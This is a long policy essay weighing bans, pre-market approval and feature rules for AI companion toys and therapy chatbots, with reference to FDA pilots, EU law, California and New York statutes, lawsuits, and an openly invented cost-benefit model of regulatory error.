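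The TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot lets selected companies treat patients before their devices are authorised, provided they work within a new payment scheme run by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that companies must show a reasonable expectation of benefit, have a plan to control risks, and collect data on how patients do. The FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients. It expects companies to use the data later to apply for authorisation in the ordinary way.

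By August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies for its pilot and planned to accept up to about forty. One of them, Limbic, offers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, receives safety alerts as they happen and can take over. Limbic's chief executive said the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind, another participant, offers an app for use alongside therapy or medication and excludes people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis.

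TEMPO reduces the delay that approval causes by letting patients use products before the FDA approves them. Companies may also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. Clinicians' oversight and the pilot's limited size make this more defensible than open sale, but a depressed 75-year-old in the pilot could still be relying on an AI therapist that the FDA has selected without yet deciding that it works.

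### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that explained a normal blood-pressure reading would be low on both scales, while one that changed insulin doses by itself would be high.

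*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a two-stage assessment modelled on the way doctors qualify. The first stage, benchmarking, uses fixed tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, like a written examination. The second, clinical confirmation, looks at how the product performs with real or simulated patients. A company might run the software on past patients' data, run it silently alongside ordinary care, or have clinicians judge its answers. The FDA is considering this approach partly because a generative model has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all.

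Assessment could continue after sale, with repeated benchmarks and clinicians reviewing samples of the product's work. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has offered a similar trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. At the committee meeting, Abrams had instead urged the FDA to examine, before authorising a model, how it might change over time, because he thought the agency too often approves first and looks for problems later.

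The paper also addresses the problem that a product's maker may know little about the model inside it. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. A device maker could then refer to a file with its owner's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a company that makes capsules for drugs and tells the FDA what is in them without telling its customers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

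These are only ideas so far. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the two scales don't yet correspond to the three device classes and don't settle which software counts as a device. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow. Patients and companies sent hundreds of comments on the new paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). For now, slow official review remains a fair argument for a temporary ban, even in medicine, where a competent authority already exists.

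### Assessment in the European Union

Besides banning some uses of AI, the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, a check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, the developer carries out the assessment itself, which makes the process less like FDA review. Medical software usually faces stricter checks, because EU device law generally requires an independent organisation, known as a notified body, to assess all but the lowest-risk products.

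The prohibitions already apply, but the duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Bans are easier to start because they require a definition and someone to enforce them, while product assessment also requires technical standards and qualified assessors.

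Toys fall under a separate EU law, the new Toy Safety Regulation (2025/2509), which entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 1 August 2030. It requires makers to assess a toy's hazards before sale, including risks to children's mental health and cognitive development as well as choking and toxic chemicals. A company selling a talking bear in France will therefore have to consider how the bear's conversation may affect a child. A maker that follows official standards covering all the requirements can usually do the assessment itself. Otherwise, it needs an outside body.

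This is the closest existing alternative to the American toy bans. It requires each maker to answer the question about attachment for its own toy, rather than settling it for the whole category. But there is no agreed way yet to measure the harm a toy does to a toddler's mental health, and a company assessing its own product has a strong incentive to find none. The timing is also unhelpful for California, whose ban ends only five months after the European rules begin to apply.

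### An approval agency for algorithms

Some scholars want AI to require approval in fields well beyond medicine. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency for this purpose. The agency would classify algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, set standards for testing them, and keep the most dangerous off the market until their makers had shown they were safe and effective. Tutt thought lawsuits after harm had occurred would work badly, because it can be very hard to establish why a complex algorithm did what it did and who is responsible.

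Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further on the burden of proof in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposing that high-risk AI be unlawful by default. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that its system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose was legitimate. The default would be the same as under a category ban, but a developer could overcome it with evidence about its own product.

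Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on the results of required experiments. They argue that it suits the most advanced general-purpose models poorly because regulators can't easily say what the product is, don't know the range of possible harms, and face a chain of companies that each control only part of the system. These objections have less force against a therapy app for adults with mild depression, which has a defined use and group of patients, but they regain some force when the supplier of the app's underlying model replaces that model.

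### Cost, delay and large firms

The main objection to approval is that it is slow and expensive, which hurts patients who are waiting and favours companies that can afford the delay. Grace Chang, whose start-up Kintsugi developed software to detect depression from the voice, told the FDA's advisers that small companies struggle with long reviews and uncertainty about whether insurers will pay. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, closed in 2025, largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT. Companies are especially reluctant to go first when they don't know what evidence the regulator will want, and the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

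UpDoc is a partial counterexample. It had raised only $18 million in seed funding when it announced its clearance, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), and the review took less than three months. But UpDoc had a predicate and needed no clinical trial. A company with a new AI treatment for depression would probably have neither advantage.

Regulators can lower the cost of review without dropping it. They can ask for less evidence when a mistake would do little harm, and the FDA already charges small businesses lower fees. Miguel Amador of Complear Health suggested to the committee that start-ups share testing facilities instead of each building their own. Files on foundation models could also save ten device makers from each investigating the same model. Even with these measures, a good trial in depressed patients will take time and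 money.

The objection is also stronger against approval than for a ban. Either rule keeps a small company that can't afford a trial out of the market, but under approval the company can look for a partner or investor to pay for one. Someone worried mainly about cost and small firms should therefore prefer letting companies sell without permission, under rules about how they design their products.

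## The case for limiting features instead

The third approach leaves talking bears on sale but forbids particular behaviour, such as urging a child to keep secrets, and holds companies liable for harm. Most American states that have passed laws on children's chatbots have done this. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists eleven states that by late June 2026 had enacted limits on what chatbots may do, though most of those laws cover only extreme harms. It lists only four bills proposing a moratorium on such toys, in California, Maryland, New York and Pennsylvania, and Maryland's had already failed.

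### The critics of bans

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, thinks parents should decide whether their children use AI companions. The federal GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from using them. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* objects that the bill gives parents no way to consent for their own child and treats 13-year-olds the same as 16-year-olds. ITIF adds that strict age checks compromise adults' privacy, that children get around many of the looser ones, and that courts may strike down the bill for restricting speech because of its content. ITIF would rather have companies disclose what kinds of conversation their companions may have with children and give parents finer controls.

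ITIF also says that most young people treat companions as a tool and don't mistake them for friends, but it gives no figures. Common Sense Media, however, found that about one in three teenagers used AI companions for social purposes, and that these teenagers often found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, argues that lawmakers should treat chatbots as California's toy safety rules treat other hazards, by naming particular hazards, setting standards for them and holding makers to those standards. Like supporters of approval, it objects that a ban gives makers no reason to compete on safety. It also expects that California will be no closer to workable rules in 2031, while foreign companies continue developing the toys.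 The comparison with existing toy rules is weaker for a child's attachment to a toy, which laboratories can't yet measure as they can lead in paint.

The Toy Association opposes moratoriums, supports studying the toys instead, and is writing its own safety guidelines, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). If the toys stay on sale during the study, children will use them before anyone knows the results.

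The Toy Association is a trade body for toy companies, so it has an obvious interest here. Its *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) tells members that the association is working with an industry coalition on California's chatbot bills. ITIF and Reason are not trade bodies, and neither ITIF's article nor Reason's testimony says who funds the organisation.

### Newsom's veto of AB 1064

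A feature rule can come close to a ban if lawmakers word it too strictly. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have stopped companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. That behaviour included encouraging self-harm, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, having sexual conversations, and putting agreement with the user ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

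Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He called the harms "abhorrent", but wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using these products at all. He argued that adolescents have to learn how AI works and how to judge its answers, which they can't do if the law keeps them from using it.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had made a similar argument against the bill, saying that no general-purpose model could pass the test. Advice on healthy eating helps most teenagers but may encourage another's eating disorder, and the model has no information about the disorder unless the user mentions it. The coalition also raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa. A kind answer might put the child's beliefs ahead of the facts.

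Bauer-Kahan answered that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The bill's sponsor blamed lobbying. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" before the veto. Lobbying may well have mattered, but the coalition had a point about the wording. Anyone can foresee that a general-purpose model will sometimes flatter a user. A law requiring reasonable precautions against flattery would be much easier to obey than one requiring a model incapable of it.

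Newsom's point about learning applies much better to a fifteen-year-old doing homework than to a toddler with a chatbot teddy bear. Less than a year after making it, he signed California's ban on chatbot toys.

### California's disclosure and crisis rules

Newsom preferred SB 243, which he signed the same month. The law requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to warn that such chatbots may not suit some minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Companies must also have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts and report on it every year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from those reports, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Anyone injured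 by a violation can sue for the same damages as under California's toy ban.

The law adds duties towards users whom the company knows to be minors. ZwillGen notes that, besides the break reminders every three hours, the company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging minors to engage in sexual conduct. These duties don't apply to a company that never learns its users' ages.

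SB 243 is a mild law that would let an AI toy bear call itself a child's best friend, as long as it disclosed that it was AI and occasionally suggested a break. The disclosure may mean very little to children under five, who, according to Senator Gounardes, can't yet tell an AI from a human.

In September 2026 Newsom signed a stricter successor, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot and requires the company to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had opposed the March version unless lawmakers amended it, though its *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) also calls the bill "an important step in the right direction".

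### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates how a chatbot may talk in much more detail. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. Some of the bans address acute dangers, such as a chatbot promoting suicide, disordered eating or drug abuse. Others are meant to prevent dependence. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the child, flatter her, or encourage her to isolate herself. The attorney general can add any other feature that simulates companionship to the list.

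The law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including general chatbots, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. These features must stay off until the company has checked that the user is an adult, and a self-declared birth date isn't enough. ITIF's complaint about age checks in the GUARD Act therefore also applies to this feature rule. New York reduces this problem by requiring companies to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company must also normally delete the age data right after the check.

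Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can order a company to pay up to $25,000 per violation, to hand over its profits from breaking the law, and to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm it trained on them.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of the features are too vague. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, a tutor that tells a pupil she has asked a good question may or may not be flattering her. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, objected more strongly to an earlier version of the bill, saying it "would effectively ban minors" from useful tools (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*). Industry groups have now made this complaint about feature rules in both states,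 which somewhat weakens the claim that such rules are the moderate alternative to a ban.

One of the twelve rules could also do harm. It bars a chatbot from using information about a child's mental health that it learned more than twelve hours earlier. This is a sensible limit on a toy that builds intimacy by remembering what a child confides. But read literally, the rule would also stop a chatbot from considering what a suicidal teenager had told it the day before.

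### One bear under both laws

New York will soon have both kinds of rule, so the same product can be considered under each. Suppose a company makes a toy bear for four-year-olds that answers questions, remembers what the child says and acts like a friend.

From 22 February 2027, the toy ban will stop anyone from selling this bear in New York. An investigator needs to establish only that it is a children's toy and that it contains an AI companion. Without the toy ban, the company could sell the bear but would have to change much of what it says:

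| What the bear does | Under the feature law |
|---|---|
| Explains why the moon changes shape | Legal |
| Says it gets lonely at night | Illegal, because it suggests human emotions |
| Calls itself her best friend | Illegal, because it claims a personal relationship |
| Tells her she is the cleverest girl in the world | Probably illegal, as flattery |
| Asks out of the blue whether she is sad | Illegal, as an unprompted question about emotions |
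| Brings up last week's quarrel with her brother | Illegal, because the information is personal and more than twelve hours old |
| Asks her not to tell her mother what they talk about | Illegal, because it encourages secrecy |

With those features removed, a toy bear would mostly answer factual questions. It couldn't pretend to be a living bear, because the law forbids a chatbot to present itself as a fictional character that is alive. Some parents would be glad to have such a toy, and a company could sell it if it managed to make it safe and still fun.

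The stripped-down bear might also escape the toy ban. New York's definition of an AI companion, which AB 1064 drew on, describes a system that simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A maker that removed all three features could argue that its bear was no longer a companion. If a product must have all three to count as a companion, removing the emotional questions alone might be enough to escape the ban, but the feature law would still forbid the bear's long memory. Neither law is in force yet, so the courts haven't tested this reading.

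Unlike the toy ban, the feature law also helps children who already have a bear. It applies to each conversation, so from January a company that still runs the chatbot inside a toy bought for Christmas 2026 must change how the chatbot talks.

### How liability is supposed to deter

Feature rules cover only the harms that lawmakers thought of. Liability is meant to deal with the rest by making it cheaper for a company to prevent an injury than to pay for it. Suppose a company sells 500,000 toy bears with a fault that will seriously injure five children, and each family could win $2 million. A company that understands it could owe $10 million will spend $3 million to fix the fault. No official has to find the fault, because the company, which knows the product best, has a reason to look for it.

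But if only one family in ten realises that the bear was to blame and sues, the company's expected bill falls to $1 million, and it saves money by not fixing the fault. For companion products, one in ten may be optimistic, because slow harm to a child's social development is hard to trace to a toy. Even if parents suspect the bear, its maker and the company that supplied the language model can blame each other. A small toy company may also have closed by the time anyone sues.

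Many people in vulnerable settings can't bring a case themselves. A four-year-old needs a parent to act for her, which SB 1119 allows. A man with psychosis who thinks the chatbot is his only ally won't complain about it, and an old woman in a care home may have no relative who visits often enough to notice a change. New York's feature law solves part of this problem by letting the attorney general act without waiting for an injured person to come forward. The attorney general's office still has to hear about the chatbot, and it must run a website for complaints.

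### Where the lawsuits stand

The lawsuits so far mostly involve the kind of harm that liability handles best, a sudden death or injury with a written record of what the chatbot told the user. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's suicide. States are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI earlier in the year, and in October eight states accused the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy.

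Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to extend it to chatbots. Companies can still raise other defences. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

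No court appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot was a defective product. A federal judge in Florida came closest in May 2025, when she allowed Sewell Setzer's mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI then settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Settlements compensate families and may frighten other companies, but a toy maker can't learn from them which designs would make it liable.

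### Testing after the harm

The most serious objection to feature rules is that they need much the same testing as approval does. Someone has to talk to an AI teddy bear for hours to find out whether it flatters children or asks them to keep secrets. An approval agency would want the results before the bear went on sale, but under a feature rule, the state may test it only after a parent complains, when the child has already had it for months.

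SB 1119 is a partial answer. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must undergo independent audits, according to the official summary on CalMatters (2026). The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The company assesses the risks before release, as it would under an approval system, but doesn't have to wait for an official's permission. This suits software that changes every few months, because a regulator with a backlog might still be reviewing a version no longer in use.

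But the audits check only whether the company has set up and followed the policies the law requires, and a company can follow its policies and still sell a harmful chatbot. The reports are confidential, and the attorney general can ask for one only with cause. Earlier versions of the bill would have sent every report to the attorney general and required a public summary each year.

Some features also need much less testing than others. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether a toy stores what a child confides for more than twelve hours or has a working break timer. But flattery and emotional appeals depend on the conversation, and a company may not discover them until thousands of children have used the product. Feature rules therefore work best when they restrict parts of the design that an inspector can see. For the rest, California relies on the company to assess its own product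 and decide whether the results are good enough to launch.

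## Comparing the costs of error

Supporters of a ban, of approval and of feature rules can all agree that some talking bears would help children and others would harm them. They disagree about quantities such as how common the harmful bears are and how many of them a test would catch. Nobody has measured these for chatbot toys, so the numbers below are invented, but they help show which disagreements change the answer.

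### Six quantities

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of products that are good | 0.6 |
| B | Benefit from each good product | 10 |
| H | Loss from each harmful product | 40 |
| q | Share of harmful products that review catches | 0.9 or 0.6 |
| r | Share of good products that review passes | 0.8 |
| c | Cost of reviewing one product | 1 |

Benefits and losses are in points, an imaginary unit for everything good or bad that a product does to its users. On average, each product is worth:

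- sB − (1 − s)H under open sale
- srB − (1 − s)(1 − q)H − c under review before sale
- 0 under a ban, because nobody gets the product

Suppose companies bring out 100 bears. The 60 good ones do 600 points of good and the 40 harmful ones do 1,600 points of harm, so allowing them all to be sold does a net 1,000 points of harm, or 10 per bear. A ban is better, even though it keeps 60 good bears from children.

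Now suppose an authority reviews every bear. It passes 48 of the good ones, worth 480 points, and spends 100 points on the reviews. If it catches 90% of the harmful bears, four reach the shops and do 160 points of damage. Review is then worth 2.2 points per bear and beats a ban. If it catches 60%, sixteen harmful bears reach the shops, the damage rises to 640 points, and review loses 2.6 points per bear. The two policies are equally good when review catches about 76% of harmful bears. In general, review beats a ban when q is greater than 1 − (srB − c) / ((1 − s)H).

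Review is better than open sale if it catches more than about 14% of the harmful bears, a much lower rate than it needs to be better than a ban. So if a test misses four harmful bears in ten, that is a good argument for a ban but a poor one for selling bears untested.

Feature rules and liability leave the bears on sale and are meant to improve them. In the example, even if the rules cost nothing to follow, open sale would beat a ban only if these measures raised the share of good bears from 60% to more than 80%, or cut the loss from each harmful bear from 40 points to less than 15.

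The earlier dispute over whether careless makers or the language model is at fault is largely about s, the share of products that are good. R.J. Cross of PIRG, who sees no reason to give children general-purpose models, presumably thinks few of the current toys are good. If only one in five were good, review would have to catch 98% of the harmful ones to beat a ban. Hardly any nudification apps are good, so even perfect review of them would be a waste of money.

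For a therapy chatbot, the benefit may be much larger, because a patient on a waiting list may have no other help. In the next table, B increases from 10 to 30 and all other values stay the same.

| Points per product | Toy bear (B = 10) | Therapy chatbot (B = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Open sale | −10 | 2 |
| Review that catches 90% | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| Review that catches 60% | −2.6 | 7 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
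| Catch rate at which review matches a ban | 76% | 16% |

Someone can consistently support a ban on chatbot toys and oppose one on therapy chatbots, even if the two products are equally dangerous and equally hard to test.

### The price of precision

A ban is easy to apply because officials don't need to know whether a particular product is good. Legal scholars have studied this trade-off as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. Rules generally cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule therefore tends to be cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often, since lawmakers pay to draft it once and save money on every case.

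Case-by-case approval has the opposite pattern of costs, because the authority pays c for each product and may pay it more than once for the same product. If changes to the underlying language model meant that a bear needed three reviews a year, at a total cost of 3 points, even review that caught 90% of harmful bears would be worth only 0.2 points per bear. The break-even catch rate would rise from 76% to about 89%.

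Critics usually complain that precise rules can forbid harmless conduct (overinclusion) or miss harmful conduct (underinclusion). *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) made this complaint part of the economics of law. In the example, overinclusion loses 6 points per bear, because 60 good bears in every 100 never reach a child. That loss is smaller than the 16 points of harm the ban prevents.

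Kaplow treats timing and complexity as separate questions, which weakens the complaint a little. A toy ban is overinclusive mainly because it is simple. Lawmakers could write a more complicated rule that exempts toy bears that have no memory and never claim to be a friend, but someone would have to check which bears qualified. New York's feature law already mixes rules and standards. Its twelve-hour limit on remembering a child's feelings is a rule, but its ban on flattery is closer to a standard, because companies won't know exactly what it means until a court decides a case.

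### Users who go elsewhere

The calculation so far gives a ban a value of zero, which assumes that children who can't have the bear use nothing in its place. Suppose half of them instead use an ordinary chatbot on a parent's phone, which nobody has assessed for small children, and that each of those children is 8 points worse off. The ban is then worth −4 points. Review would need to catch only about 51% of harmful bears to match that, and even the weaker form of review, at −2.6, is better than the ban.

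That comparison is slightly unfair to the ban, because it assumes that a child whose chosen bear fails review gets an approved one instead. If half of those children ended up with the phone, break-even would be about 60%, and a ban and the weaker review would be almost exactly tied.

Displacement can also favour a ban. If most of the children turned to picture books or a grandfather, the ban could be worth more than zero, and review would have to be better than before to beat it. So what children would do instead can matter as much as the quality of the tests.

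### Banning now and testing later

Many supporters of a moratorium on the toys expect it to be temporary and hope that researchers will use the time to develop better tests. To estimate the benefit of waiting for those tests, we can again ignore displacement and treat the points as yearly totals over fifteen years, weighting every year equally.

| Years 1–5 | Years 6–15 | Total per product |
|---|---|---|
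| Ban | Review that catches 90% | 22 |
| Review that catches 60% | Review that catches 90% | 9 |
| Ban, with no useful evidence | Ban | 0 |
| Ban, with no useful evidence | Review that catches 60% | −26 |
| Ban, with no useful evidence | Open sale | −100 |

A ban followed by good review does best, because it avoids five years of harm from a poor test. But that advantage depends on research during the ban producing a good test. Suppose weak review would certainly lead to a good test after five years, because officials would learn from the bears on sale, while a ban might not. If lawmakers kept the ban whenever the research failed, the ban would need at least a 41% chance of producing a good test to be the better choice.

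The last row is the most worrying for a moratorium with a sunset clause. If the ban lapses before anyone has built a review system, the bears go on open sale, and the five years of the ban do nothing to prevent the ten bad years that follow.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. They argued that the prospect of learning more gives preservation an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. Economists use this term for what a government gains by keeping its options open while it learns.

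*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a two-period version of the argument that also applies to the bears. Suppose that all bears are alike, with a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being harmful, and that they cannot be removed once they are on sale. Research will settle which they are before the second period. A government that waits will then release the bears only if they are good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. A government that ignores the research expects an average loss of 10 points from releasing them, so it never will, and it values waiting at 0. The difference of 6 points is the quasi-option value. Releasing the bears at once would be right only if they did more than 16 points of good in the first period.

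Waiting isn't always right, even when a mistake would be permanent. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as reducing the benefits of going ahead, which a government must still weigh against the costs. Waiting also has no extra value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The OECD lists an opportunity to gather new information as one of three conditions for this value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility.

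How the information arrives also matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that happens whether or not development goes ahead from learning that requires development. Botanists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. The case for going ahead at least a little is stronger when that is the only way to learn. Researchers can watch a child play with a bear for an afternoon without anyone selling it, but they can't find out how five years with the bear affect a child's friendships unless some children live with one for that long.

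Those children need not include every child in the country. In the example, letting one family in twenty buy unreviewed bears for five years would lose only 2.5 points per product. If the trial produced a good test, the fifteen-year total would be 19.5 points, far better than the 9 points from general sale under weak review.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) derives a similar policy more formally. In its model, developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their AI may do, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. A tax on expected harm fails because the regulator doesn't know how a developer will respond to it. The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator either permits release or requires a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. The FDA's TEMPO pilot is a rough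 example, but it admits patients who need treatment, which is easier to justify than testing whether a toy harms toddlers.

A limited test of a companion product has two weaknesses. The first is that, in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a test with fewer users may reveal nothing, and a small trial could easily miss a rare harm. The second is that ending the test may hurt users. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that reveal their effects only after they begin and that are costly to undo. Testing a companion bear would be difficult to undo in a similar way, because taking the bear away would hurt a child who has come to love it.

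### Why expecting to know more may not be enough

A government that expects to know more in five years could treat that as a reason to be stricter now, but also as a reason to wait. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, a critic of early AI regulation, who wants to postpone rules aimed at threats to humanity's survival until regulators know more.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, tested the idea with a product that is free to use now but may turn out to be toxic, and whose damage grows with total use. This example fits attachment to a toy fairly well, if the harm builds up with the hours a child spends talking to it. They compared two societies that face the same risk today, one that expects research to reveal more about the danger and one that expects to learn nothing. They asked which should use less of the product in the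 meantime.

A society that expects research has a reason to be less careful now, because it can adjust later and avoid the worst mistakes. But its later choices will depend on what the research finds, which makes its future more uncertain. This also gives it a reason for caution, since a cautious society prepares for uncertainty by using less now.

Which reason is stronger depends on how people feel about risk. If v is the value people get from consumption, their risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, which measures how much they dislike gambles. Their prudence is P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much an uncertain future makes them save. Better information justifies more caution today only if P is at least 2A. For a common type of value function, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle whether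 a real government should be more or less cautious.

Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. In one simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, better information cut early use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if society could not reverse the build-up. With a coefficient of 2, the effects of better information and irreversibility worked against each other, and better information sometimes increased early use. The case for a moratorium is therefore stronger when it rests on harm that children can't recover from than when it rests only on the hope of knowing more by 2031.

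### Who looks for the harm

This learning happens only if somebody pays for it. The maker of a bear is often best placed to investigate whether it is harmful, but may prefer not to know. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend its resources either on developing a product or on finding out whether it is harmful. In the model, the regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market, and it is too ready to ban products because it cares more about consumers than about profits.

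They find that a regulator should have the power to ban a product without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large. When the expected harm is moderate, the law should allow higher fines but forbid such bans. Their examples of precautionary bans that went well include the American ban on thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Their examples of bans that went badly include the American ban on cyclamate, a sweetener for which other countries found little evidence of harm.

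The rules that lead the regulator to make good decisions also discourage companies from investigating whether their products are harmful. If a toy bear stays on sale as long as nobody knows of any harm, a maker that discovers harm gains nothing and is fined. If the bear is banned until somebody establishes how harmful it is, the maker has a reason to find out, unless the fine afterwards would take all its profit. To get companies to do this research, a government may have to accept a rule that leads to worse decisions, such as one that allows bans without proof even when the expected harm is small. California's and New York's bans don't give makers this incentive, because neither lets a maker get an exemption by providing evidence.

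The model of Figueroa and colleagues is mainly about products, such as asbestos, that companies can't easily modify after discovering a harm. It fits AI toys less well, because a toy maker can rewrite an AI teddy bear's instructions in an afternoon. This makes investigation more useful than it is in the model, but new instructions won't fix the problem if the harm comes from the child's friendship with the toy itself.

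### What the points leave out

Adding up points assumes that a gain to one child can make up for a loss to another. In the example, good review produces a net gain of 220 points for every 100 bears, after subtracting 160 points of harm to the children who get the four harmful ones. Those children may well be the lonely or anxious ones Senator Gounardes worries about, while the benefits go to children who would have been fine with blocks and dolls. If lawmakers count a loss to a vulnerable child double, review has to catch about 88% of the harmful bears to do better than a ban.

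An average is also a poor measure of the risk that many children will be harmed at once. Twenty toys built on the same language model may all fail on the same day after an update, and a government might reasonably accept a worse average outcome to avoid that.

The child also has not consented to the bear, because a parent chooses it. An adult with depression can choose a therapy chatbot for himself, at least when he is well enough to judge it, and many people would see his choice as a reason to allow the product even if its expected harms slightly outweighed its benefits. Respect for choice supports selling the bear only to the extent that parents have the authority to decide for their children.

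Someone who thinks that selling a small child an artificial friend violates the child's rights will reject the calculation. On that view, the pleasure other children get from their bears can't justify the wrong, so no values of s, B and H would make open sale acceptable. A weaker version of the view could still use the points, but only to choose among policies that respect the child's rights.

### When every option is risky

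Real governments also lack the numbers, so people who support early action often turn to the precautionary principle. They have some historical support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that regulators often ignored possible harms because nobody had proved a cause, as with asbestos and lung disease, and that proof often came too late.

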